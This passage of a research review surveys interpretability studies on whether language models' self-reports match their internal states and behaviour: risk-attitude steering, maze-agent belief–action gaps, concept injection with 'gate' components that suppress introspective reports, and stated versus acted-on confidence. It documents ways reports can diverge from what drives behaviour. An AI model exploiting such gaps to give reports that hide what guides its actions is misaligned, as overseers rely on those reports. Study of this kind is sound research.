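The steering study kept report and behaviour in separate contexts and applied the same internal change to both. It used four open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. In the Columbia Card Task, a model was told how many of 32 face-down cards were loss cards, what each good card would earn and what a loss card would cost, and then said how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it said how many times it would pump a balloon. Each pump earned money, but the balloon would burst at an unknown point, and everything earned would then be lost.

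One of the questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements about personality, none of which mention risk. Kocielnik and colleagues combined its scores according to an earlier finding that human risk-takers tend to be more extraverted and open, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious. In the other questionnaire, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on horse races.

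The nine methods of building a steering direction fall into four families, according to where the contrast between risk and caution came from.

| Family | Methods | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Commands to flip as many cards as possible or very few; stated intentions to follow a gain-seeking or a loss-averse strategy |
| Own choices | 2 | Rounds of the task in which the model itself would flip many cards or few, compared by averages or by a trained classifier |
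| Risk descriptions | 3 | Descriptions of people who take or avoid risks, or who seek or avoid thrills; the model's own replies while playing a bold or a cautious character |
| Big Five profiles | 2 | Personality descriptions that never mention risk, used together or built up from five separate traits |

The researchers also made balloon versions of the directions in the first two families, since those refer to a particular task.

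To steer, they added each direction *v*, scaled to length 1, at every token position and at every second layer in the middle part of the network:

*h* ← *h* + ασ*v*

σ is the standard deviation of the model's ordinary activations along *v*. Its value differs between a questionnaire and a card game, so "the same strength" means the same number of standard deviations in each setting. The main experiments used α = 1.

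### Scoring against random directions

Kocielnik and colleagues scored the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers, so randomness in sampling text did not affect the scores. For the card task, the score was the log-odds that the model would flip more than 16 cards, which is half the deck. They steered the model once towards risk and once towards caution, and called the difference between the two scores the swing. For example, if the probability of flipping more than 16 cards is 40% when the model is steered towards caution and 60% when it is steered towards risk, the log-odds are −0.41 and 0.41, and the swing is about 0.81.

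Any push to a model's activations changes its answers a little, so the researchers measured the swings from eight random directions in each model and divided all the other swings by the standard deviation of these eight. If the random swings had a standard deviation of 0.1, the swing in the example would count as about 8 standard deviations (SDs). An effect had to be more than 3.5 SDs from the random average, in the intended direction, to count as real. This is stricter than testing whether an effect differs from zero, which would have detected changes of a fraction of a card because each result averaged up to 20 variations in wording, layers and assigned role.

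### A double dissociation

Each cell was one combination of a method, a model and a task or questionnaire. Directions from risk descriptions and Big Five profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report cells but in none of the 40 behaviour cells. Directions from the model's own choices passed it in all 16 behaviour cells, but their typical effect on self-report was within the random range. Task instructions passed it in 11 of 16 behaviour cells and 24 of 32 self-report cells.

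| Family | Median effect on behaviour (SDs) | Median effect on self-report (SDs) |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five Inventory, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Weak steering does not explain the missing effect on behaviour. As α rose from 0.5 to 8, the average effect of the trait directions (risk descriptions and Big Five profiles) on behaviour stayed between 0 and 1.3 SDs, and no 95% interval went above 2.9. This is close to the equivalence test needed to claim that behaviour was preserved, but the limit of 3.5 SDs reflects how much random directions disturb a model, not how large a change in gambling would matter. A few individual cells exceeded this limit at higher strengths. In Qwen, some trait directions meant to increase risk-taking made the model more cautious at cards.

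They also gave the models the same descriptions as system prompts. At α = 1, the prompts typically had about 11 times the effect of steering. They then computed behaviour's share of each method's total effect, where 0.5 means an equal effect on behaviour and self-report. The median share was 0.15 for trait descriptions and 0.51 for task instructions. Telling a model that it is a thrill-seeker therefore mainly changes what it says about itself, even at full strength, though prompts shifted the balance somewhat towards behaviour.

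Some of the measurements are weaker than others. The models rarely answered the balloon question with a bare number, so its scores depend on answers that received only about 4% of the probability. On DOSPERT, the models most affected by random directions were not the ones most affected by the other directions, so SDs are a poor common scale and the figure of 33.4 is hard to interpret. One of the Big Five methods used wording very close to the Big Five Inventory's statements, so part of its effect on that questionnaire may come from the shared vocabulary.

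### What the directions from choices represent

The own-choice directions seem largely specific to the task they came from, so they probably don't represent a true attitude to risk that the models' self-descriptions miss. A general willingness to take risks should affect both gambling tasks, but these directions kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers used them on the other task. In one case, a direction from balloon choices changed the balloon score by 1.63 log-odds and the card score by 0.03.

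A simpler interpretation is that the direction for the card task may represent something like "this round is favourable". To build it, the researchers ranked rounds with different numbers of loss cards, gains and losses by how many cards the model would flip, then subtracted the activations for the low-ranked rounds from those for the high-ranked ones. But flipping many cards is also sensible when a round has few loss cards. A model steered with this direction would therefore flip more cards without liking risk any more than before. Its questionnaire answers would stay the same, because a questionnaire contains no round to judge.

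If this is right, the double dissociation is between describing a trait and judging a particular bet. That would still be a reason not to predict bets from questionnaires, but it wouldn't show that a model has a risk attitude that it misreports. People show a similar pattern. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which people's answers agreed across risk questionnaires, but their behaviour on gambling tasks correlated only weakly with those answers and across tasks.

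### Surface cues in the task instructions

Only the directions derived from task instructions changed both outputs, which made them the best candidates for a shared disposition. However, an instruction to take maximum risks by flipping as many cards as possible is also an instruction to produce a large number. The researchers built twelve directions for surface features of this kind, such as requests for large quantities, the format of a rating scale and agreement with questionnaire items. One of these, derived from instructions to always turn over many cards or always turn over few, with no mention of risk, shifted choices in the card task more than the direction derived from the risk-taking instruction.

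They then projected all twelve surface directions out of each steering vector. Task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%), and the remaining effect did not pass the threshold at any strength. Weighted by the size of each original effect, the figure was 14%. The own-choice directions kept 74% of their effect on behaviour, and the three families that moved self-report each kept 64–66% of their effect on it.

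These results make a shared risk disposition in the task instructions unlikely, but they don't rule it out. In both gambling tasks, a larger number always means a larger risk, so removing the quantity may also remove part of a real policy of taking risks. A task in which the riskier choice is the smaller number would separate quantity from risk. If steering with task instructions still raised the number in that task, the effect would depend on the quantity cue, not on risk.

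### Removing a direction from the vector or from the model

Researchers can apply the projection that removed the surface cues to the steering vector before adding it, or to the model's activations while it runs. Removing a direction from the vector tests whether the effect depends on that direction being in the vector itself. Removing it from the activations at every layer and token position tests whether the effect depends on that direction at any point in the computation that produces the answer.

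Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and the direction to remove is (0, 1). The two are at right angles, so removing the direction from the vector leaves it unchanged. Now suppose a later layer copies the first component of the activations into the second, and the answer depends on the second. Removing (0, 1) from the activations after that layer then removes the vector's effect on the answer, even though the vector has no component in that direction.

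Kocielnik and colleagues first checked whether the vectors for behaviour and self-report overlapped. Removing the trait directions from the steering vectors left 97% of the task instructions' effect on behaviour and 92% of the own-choice directions' effect. Removing the own-choice directions left 102% of the task instructions' effect on self-report, a gain within the margin of error. The vectors' effects on one output therefore depended very little on any overlap with the vectors that moved the other.

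The two kinds of removal gave different results when the researchers used other families that move the same output.

| Effect tested | Left after removal from the vector | Left after removal from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions on behaviour | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices on behaviour | 92% | 40% |
| Risk descriptions on self-report | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles on self-report | 76% | 32% |

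The larger losses in the last column suggest that different pushes feed into some of the same later processing. Most of this is evidence about several routes to one output, not about a link between report and behaviour. The own-choice figure of 40% may be weak evidence about that link, because that test removed the task-instruction family, whose directions also move self-report.

The self-report directions overlapped more than the averages in the table suggest. When the researchers removed all the other self-report families from the vector at once, risk descriptions kept only 7% of their effect and Big Five profiles kept 33%. Removing one family at a time had hidden this overlap because the remaining families still contained much of what they all shared.

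Removing the twelve surface directions from the activations eliminated steering of self-report in every family, while removing twelve random directions had almost no effect. So even directions that contain little about questionnaires seem to act through whatever the model uses to produce a rating. But removing the surface directions also changed the answers of unsteered models. It may simply have damaged their ability to answer, in which case we could infer nothing from the result about a shared representation of risk.

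### How weakly the two outputs are coupled

If later layers kept a model's words consistent with its choices, it would be hard to push the two opposite ways. The researchers tested this by combining a direction that moves behaviour with one that moves self-report. When both pushed the same way, report and behaviour changed together in 91% of cases. When they pushed opposite ways, report and behaviour moved apart in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model.

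These figures are based only on the signs of the two changes, so a small change counts as much as a large one. Two unrelated changes would also have opposite signs about half the time. The best evidence is therefore that opposite changes rose from 8.5% of cases to 77.4% on average when the researchers reversed the self-report direction.

Self-report and choice were somewhat coupled. The rate at which they moved in opposite directions fell by 3.8 percentage points for each standard deviation by which the behaviour direction, used alone, already moved self-report the same way as choice. Steering them in opposite directions was much less reliable than steering them the same way in Ministral, but just as reliable in Qwen.

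If one push changes only the report, another changes only the behaviour, and their effects add up, then using both with opposite signs must separate the two outputs. The combined experiment therefore adds to the double dissociation only by showing that the effects do roughly add up, and that nothing in these models reliably restores agreement between report and behaviour.

### Separate generators or separate readouts

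The opposite changes in the two outputs rule out a simple model in which every push acts on a single internal level of risk-seeking that raises both. State-trace analysis tests whether the points fall on a single curve, and these do not. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the gap between report and behaviour lies in the models' representations and is not merely an effect of the questions. Their results support this as far as steering goes, because the same push had different effects in the two settings.

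Ratings and card choices can be moved separately even if both normally depend on the same earlier state. An added direction can bypass that state by acting only on the readout for ratings or only on the readout for card choices. The experiment adds its directions across much of the middle of the network, where they could affect these readouts.

The angle between two directions also doesn't show whether they lead to separate mechanisms. The study cites an earlier search that found more than 800 steering directions at right angles to one another, all of which made a model write code. Similarly, a trait description and a set of card choices could yield directions at right angles even if both outputs normally depended on a third direction that neither method found.

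The steering results favour separate representations or separate readouts over one tightly coupled disposition, but they can't distinguish between the first two. They also come from small models making single decisions, and may not extend to larger models or longer tasks. Steering shows what an added direction can do, which may differ from what the model does without it. Testing whether self-descriptions and choices share a source would require finding the states that cause them in the unsteered model, and then blocking those states. A shared source is still worth looking for, because models fine-tuned to make risky choices can come to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

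### A readable state that does not move a wager

A direction can also accurately track a property of a situation without visibly affecting behaviour. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and less once they have settled it.

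Walsh and Barkett first asked 25 models to choose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5 after various gains and losses. The models reacted to the wording, but not as people do, and they wagered more after larger settled losses. Walsh and Barkett then used 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was settled to build a direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. At layer 18, this direction correctly ordered 91% of 756 new pairs and 81% of 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice.

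Across all prompts, wagers were about 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in the signal along this direction. Adjusting for features such as the subject of the prompt and the amount at stake reduced the difference to 5 francs, which was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the size of the internal difference had almost no correlation with the difference in wager (0.07) or in risk level (0.001). Steering showed no clear link either, since the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether Walsh and Barkett pushed towards "settled" or towards "on paper", and the median change was always zero.

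The researchers argue that stronger steering would not have helped, because even weak steering should have had opposite effects in the two directions. This doesn't follow, because noise can hide the effects of weak steering. Their own check also raises doubts. When they asked Gemma to label each scenario as "settled" or "on paper", steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" labels only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed near chance. Some of these prompts mistakenly contained the instruction twice, and the check used a slightly different steering direction.

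The steering barely changed the model's label for the state, so its small effect on wagers is weak evidence that the state has no influence on them. It acted at one layer and only at the last token, so the model could still have used the unedited information from earlier positions. Walsh and Barkett limit their conclusion to this setup. The study supports the narrower point that an accurate readout of a state need not provide a way to control behaviour, but it doesn't separate report from control, because neither changed much.

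### Knowing about the wall and walking into it

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a maze. At every step, the model was given a text map with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal, then reasoned in writing and chose a direction. The researchers examined three steps at which it chose a direction blocked by a wall. When they gave it the same map and asked about the neighbouring squares, its answers correctly identified that direction as blocked.

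These cases show a mismatch between report and behaviour, but not its cause. Asking about the wall required a separate run, in which the model may have worked out something it had not considered when it moved. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Three examples also can't show how common such mismatches are.

A larger analysis tracked the model's reports and preferred moves as its reasoning progressed. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with at least one of the six reports about the current map becoming correct or incorrect. Of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, 66 happened while all six reports remained correct. The model might still have changed its view of something the six questions did not cover, such as the length of a route.

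Okcu and colleagues also defined a measure of how far an action departs from what the model appears to believe and want. They estimated its beliefs about the state of the maze from its activations, and the value it placed on each state from its choices. The belief–action gap is

*R* = maxₐ E[value after action *a*] − E[value after the chosen action]

where E averages over the states the model might believe it is in. If moving left has an expected value of 2 and the model moves right for an expected value of 1.5, the gap is 0.5. After the model had reasoned in writing, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, even though its position in the maze became harder to read from its activations. Better choices did not seem to require a sharper internal map. But the gap is only as good as the estimated values, which predicted just 45% of the model's moves in new states after reasoning and 29% before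 it, when guessing among four directions would give 25%.

Finally, the researchers tried to redirect the model's moves. Near the end of its reasoning, its activations indicated how firmly it favoured one move. Adding a direction associated with another move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Editing the written reasoning had much more effect. When the researchers appended a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched in every case where it had given its original move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%.

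The failed edit does not show that the model ignores its internal state. The activations revealed how decided the model was, not which move it was about to make. Replacing the whole residual stream over the last 12 reasoning tokens with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in up to 20.8% of cases, so these activations have some influence on the choice. The rest of the written reasoning remained in the context, and the model could still use it when choosing a move.

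## Components that decide whether an internal state is reported

When a model describes its attitude to risk, researchers have no independent record of the state it is describing. Concept injection avoids this problem because researchers create the state themselves. They can trace it through the network to find the components that turn it into a "yes" or "no" report. Blocking those components stops the report. To separate report from control, researchers must also measure whether the injected concept still affects the model's other output, such as a story it writes, while the report is blocked.

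### Concept injection step by step

Lindsey's main experiment works as follows.

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and record the residual stream just before it responds. Subtract the average over prompts about other words to get a vector for "bread".
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
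3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On injection trials, add the vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the response.
5. Have another language model judge whether the response claims a detection before it mentions the concept, and whether it names the concept correctly.

Lindsey tested nine production versions of Claude. The two best, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most favourable injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Some others succeeded less often. None of the nine claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes raised many false alarms. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, never named injected concepts more often than they raised false alarms.

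A model that gives no false alarms might still say "yes" to any question after an injection. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also considered whether the model claims to detect an injection just so it can mention the concept. When he invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still reported an injection in 18% of 50 trials.

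The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised an injected concept.

### Gates that favour the answer "No"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how an injected concept affects the model's answer in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37. The model reported an injection in about 39% of trials, with no false alarms. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 45 with its average output without injection reduced detection to 24%, the largest drop for any single layer.

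The researchers examined the MLPs using transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP and split its computation into many small features. They picked out the 200 features that most strongly favoured "No" over "Yes" just before the answer, and called them gates. Many gates are most active when there is no injection and weaken as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted. The model therefore answers "No" by default, and an injection leads to "yes" largely by switching that default off.

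Macar and colleagues clamped the gates at their uninjected values during an injection, which cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into a run with no injection, the model claimed an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Neither intervention had a meaningful effect when applied to the 200 features that most strongly favoured "Yes".

Other features, called evidence carriers, suppress the gates. These are most common at layer 38, immediately after the injection, and their activity rises steadily with the injection's strength. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is "granite", and others to interjections in informal text. Ablating the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most influential gate. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and ablating the top-ranked ones reduced detection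 only modestly. The evidence that they change the answer is therefore weaker than the evidence that the gates do.

The "yes"-bias objection has some support in other models. Macar and colleagues cite Victor Godet's finding that injection in Mistral-22B favoured "yes" about as much for questions like "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injection. Their best argument against the objection uses reversed vectors. If a vector caused detection only by overlapping with a direction that favours "Yes", the reversed vector should favour "No". They steered Gemma with the difference between two concepts, then with the reverse of that difference. In 23.3% of pairs where Gemma often detected both concepts, it reported an injection both times, which a single direction favouring "Yes" cannot explain.

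The default "No" appears to come from training. Gemma's base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In the trained model, at a lower injection strength, removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A missing report may therefore reflect a high threshold for reporting, a possibility also raised in the dispute over blindsight.

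With the gates clamped, the researchers also wrote the start of the model's answer ("Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about") and left the model to name the concept. The rate of correct answers fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so information about the concept was still reaching the output. But naming the concept is technically another report about the same state. The gate experiments did not test whether the concept still influenced a story or a choice, so they locate a gate on reports but don't separate report from control.

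### Whether to report and which position to name

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that needs neither transcoders nor a judge. The prompt lists ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the affected word's label or "none", and they read its answer from the scores for the first output token.

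The experiment tested three small open models, using concepts that each model had located well in earlier trials. On new trials, Qwen3-4B named the right position 54% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%. Llama's results are harder to interpret than the others' because it also named a position in 37% of runs without an injection.

The researchers then searched the middle layers for the set of 32 attention heads that together had the most influence on whether the model named any position. They call these gate heads. They also found one or two router heads, in a single later layer, that influence which position the model names. When they forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different word, that word's label became the most common answer, appearing in 63% of runs on Qwen, 70% on Llama and 36% on Gemma.

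The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model answered "none". "Off" means the researchers clamped the heads at their values from a run without an injection.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, no other change | 37.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| Injection, router heads off | 49.3 | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| Injection, gate heads off | 81.5 | 60.7 | 80.7 |
| Injection, gate heads off, position supplied through router heads | 76.3 | 53.9 | 73.7 |
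| No injection | 89.4 | 62.8 | 87.8 |

Switching off the gate heads could have kept information about the position from reaching the router heads, which come later. Zou and colleagues tested this by replacing the router heads' outputs with those from an injected run. This recovered only 12–19% of the lost position reports.

A simplified example shows why. The model reports a position only if it scores higher than the other nine positions and "none". Suppose "none" scores 5, the injected position 3 and each of the others 1. If the gate heads add 3 to every position, the injected position has the highest score, at 6. If they add nothing, "none" has the highest score, so the router heads can rank the injected position first among the ten without the model reporting it. The roles of the gate and router heads are less separate in practice, since switching off the router heads also increases "none"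 answers.

In another test, Zou and colleagues took a run with no injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of runs and the position from the gate heads' run in 3–5%.

Random directions of the same length produced no more position reports than runs without an injection. The researchers conclude that the models respond to what was injected and not merely to a disturbance. But they had chosen the concepts from a large vocabulary because the models located them well, and had not selected the random directions at all, so this selection may explain part of the difference between concepts and random directions.

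They measured only one outcome, the position label. They switched the gate heads off only at the end of the prompt, so the concept remained in the activations at the injected word and could still affect another task. Asking the model to write a sentence about that word, with the same heads off, would show whether it does.

### Information that remains after the model says "no"

In Lindsey's experiment the injection continues while the model answers, so the model might be responding to an ongoing disturbance. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped the injection before asking the question. They injected a concept into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a user's message and a fixed reply. They then removed the injection but kept the vectors the transformer had stored for each position, which later positions can attend to. Finally,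 they added a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought.

The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But in earlier layers, the logit lens gave "yes" a much higher probability after an injection than without one. The difference peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then shrank sharply in the last two or three. With an added text explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" in the final answer rose to 39.9% after an injection, compared with 0.8% without one. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same text reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

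Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used other questions to check whether injection might simply favour "yes" or make the model less certain of every answer. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points for clear factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The change was up to 8.0 points for matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and up to 25.8 points for questions that often confuse people, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

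The factual questions are a poor test of a general push towards "yes". A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If the probability of "yes" to a factual question starts at 0.001%, the same push raises it only to 0.08%, too small a change to stand out. The opinion questions are a better test because their probability of "yes" starts near 50%, and the push would raise it to about 99%. Their small average change is evidence against a uniform push, unless large rises on some questions cancelled out large falls on others.

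The factual questions help with the uncertainty objection. If injection shrank the log-odds of every answer towards zero by the same factor, a factor large enough to raise "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% on the injection question would also raise it from 0.001% to about 27% on the factual questions, which would be obvious. The results therefore don't fit a uniform push towards "yes" or a uniform loss of certainty. But under several prompts, answers to the confusing questions moved more than answers to the injection question, so uncertainty could still explain part of the effect.

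The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, and varied the order of the list. When they read the answer at layer 62 under the most favourable prompt, they identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". This reading removed 1.66 of the 3.17 bits of uncertainty about which concept they had injected. Under the same prompt, the model's yes-or-no answers were at chance.

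Information about the concept can therefore remain in the late layers even when the answer shows no sign of it. The study did not intervene on the components that weaken the signal or measure what else the stored concept influenced. Gates like those in Gemma are a plausible cause of the late drop, but the study did not look for them.

### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Llama 3.1 405B reached 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 to 50 trials without one.

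When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual but have no access to what it is, so they guess a common, concrete word unless steering pushes them towards the right one. However, the researchers told the judge to be "extremely lenient" about what counted as correct. If the judge accepted some near misses, the models' errors would look less related to the injected concept than they were.

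When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but for injections at layer 50 and later, it mentioned the injected concept much less often. Correct names also appeared later in the response than wrong guesses. For injections at layer 35, wrong guesses came after about 12 words and correct names after about 43. These results fit the view that the model detects an injection first and that continued steering later supplies the concept.

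If so, a correct name may be an ordinary effect of steering on word choice, as in Lindsey's "love" example, which would make it closer to control than to report. Clamping the gates in Gemma would then come close to a dissociation, because it reduced detection by about three quarters and correct naming by only a fifth. But naming did fall, and the model was still completing a sentence about an injected thought. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and naming depend on largely different layers, with some overlap. A firmer test would be to clamp the gates while the model writes a story and count how often the concept appears.

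Lederman and Mahowald found a more specific form of "yes"-bias. Qwen rarely said "yes" to simple questions whose answer was "no", but at many layers it said that another model had received an injection as often as it said so of itself. Even at layer 30, where its answers about itself differed more from those about the other model, strong steering made it claim to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent responses and agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. Both rates were lower than its rate of detecting injections at that layer, so this bias accounts for some of the detections but not all.

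The researchers also examined trials in which the models answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell near the output. Injection lowered this ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was "no", so the increase was not a general effect of steering. As in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study, a sign of the injection appeared in earlier layers but not in the final answer. Lederman and Mahowald measured other claims under steering, but they did not block the detection report and then test a separate behaviour.

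### Matching interventions by their impact

A model that responds only to disturbance may report meaningful injections more often than random ones of the same length, because meaningful injections usually disrupt the output more. Ferrara's masked-introspection study therefore matches random injections to meaningful ones by their effect on next-word probabilities. If a model still reports the meaningful injections more often, general disruption is unlikely to be the reason.

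Ferrara applied this matching to only two of his eight models and used random directions of length 1 in the other six. This matters little for his main conclusion, since the models could not even distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones. It would matter more for positive results, such as those of Zou and colleagues. They matched their random directions by length, so differences in impact could explain part of the contrast they found.

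Ferrara measured how well the reports distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones. His measure is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run receives a higher detection score than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5, and the models scored about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs. Yet a linear classifier that read the models' activations identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the yes-or-no answer never varied, but the model's confidence in it distinguished the runs with a score of 0.647.

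A closed gate would produce a constant answer alongside a readable internal signal, but Ferrara did not search for gates, and the signal might instead have no route to the answer. His models had at most 15 billion parameters. Size alone can't explain the failure, because Zou and colleagues obtained reports from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, though they had chosen the concepts, layers and strengths that gave the best results.

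Ferrara's design also records the model's score on an ordinary benchmark task, so it can detect an internal change that affects this score while the report stays at chance. This would be behaviour without report, but it could not show that the two use separate routes, because the model did not report the change to begin with. To show that they do, researchers would have to start with a model that reports the change, such as Ferrara's fine-tuned copy, then block the report and check that the change still affects the score.

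## Stated confidence and the confidence that guides action

A model can report 80% confidence in an answer, and it can also withhold the answer and reply "I don't know". Confidence suits a comparison of report and control better than attitudes to risk do, because the stated confidence and the decision to withhold are both supposed to depend on the chance that the answer is right, which researchers can check against the facts.

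Here, monitoring means forming an internal estimate of whether an answer is right. The report is the confidence the model states, and control is using the estimate to decide whether to answer, abstain or seek help. Monitoring can fail on its own, and Singh and colleagues point out that a model may then give a correct answer with badly misjudged confidence.

### Confidence and the threshold for acting on it

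Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, describe abstention as a comparison between confidence C and a threshold T:

P(abstain) = σ((T − C)/τ)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and τ sets how gradually the model shifts from answering to abstaining. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the estimated threshold is about 77% and the estimated τ is about 20 percentage points. With these values, the model abstains half the time when its confidence is 77% and about 73% of the time when its confidence is 57%. Raising the threshold to 97% while confidence stays at 77% would also make it abstain about 73% of the time. An abstention rate alone therefore can't show whether an intervention changed a model's confidence or its threshold.

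The threshold can also make a model's behaviour look inconsistent with its confidence. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to ask a stronger model for help whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. The threshold at which it asked for help half the time was roughly 1.80C − 97.6, where C is its confidence in percent. At 80% confidence, it therefore asked for help about half the time when the threshold was only 46%. This kind of mismatch can arise even if the model's reports and behaviour depend on the same confidence estimate.

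### When the estimate forms

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might form an estimate earlier and retrieve it on request. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested these possibilities, mainly on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B. The model read a question, its own earlier answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so any confidence signal at the line break must have formed before the request.

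The researchers first replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with average values, which reduced stated confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation at the line break, at a single layer, brought back part of the rating, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the activation at the last token of the prompt brought back almost all of the rating, but only after layer 30. Restoring the activation at the token just after the line break had no effect.

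That result could mean that the line break stores the answer itself, which the model evaluates later. To check, the researchers copied the line break's activation from one question to another. A low-confidence activation lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. These changes were larger than those caused by swaps between questions with similar confidence.

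They then gave the model a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked attention between particular positions over 12 layers at a time.

| Attention blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the last token to the question and answer | about 10%, the same as a comparison block |
| From the last token to the line break | up to about 21%, around layers 30–36 |
| From the line break to the answer | about 20%, around layers 22–28 |

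The order of the layers suggests that the model gathers information from the answer at the line break and later retrieves it at the last token. The estimate also reflects more than the probabilities with which the model chose its words. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

But most ratings stayed the same under every block. With a longer prompt that listed the confidence categories, blocking the last token's attention to the line break had no effect, possibly because some of the hundred or more tokens in between already carried the signal. Kumaran and colleagues think the model produces ratings mainly, but not only, by forming the signal early and retrieving it later. They measured how their interventions changed stated confidence and did not test whether the same signal affects abstention.

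### Steering the decision to abstain

The abstention study did the reverse. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a confidence direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining and questions where it preferred answering only slightly. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. At the strongest settings, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

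In a mediation analysis, they attributed 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule linking confidence to abstention. The 67% figure is close to circular because they measured the shift as the change in the gap between the probability of the best real answer and the probability of abstaining. The software always picked the most likely option, so the model abstained exactly when that gap was negative. They had also built the steering direction from differences in this gap, so the direction may represent a preference for abstaining, the fifth option, as much as confidence in the four real answers.

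Stated confidence came from separate, unsteered runs. It helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for the probability of the chosen answer. This suggests that the two outputs share some information, but it doesn't show that steering one would change the other.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, comes closer to linking stated confidence with the confidence that guides action. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, and in a separate call they decided whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran scored how well the ratings separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and how well they separated answers the model showed from answers it withheld, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across eight models, the score for the model's own decision averaged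 0.16 higher than the score for correctness.

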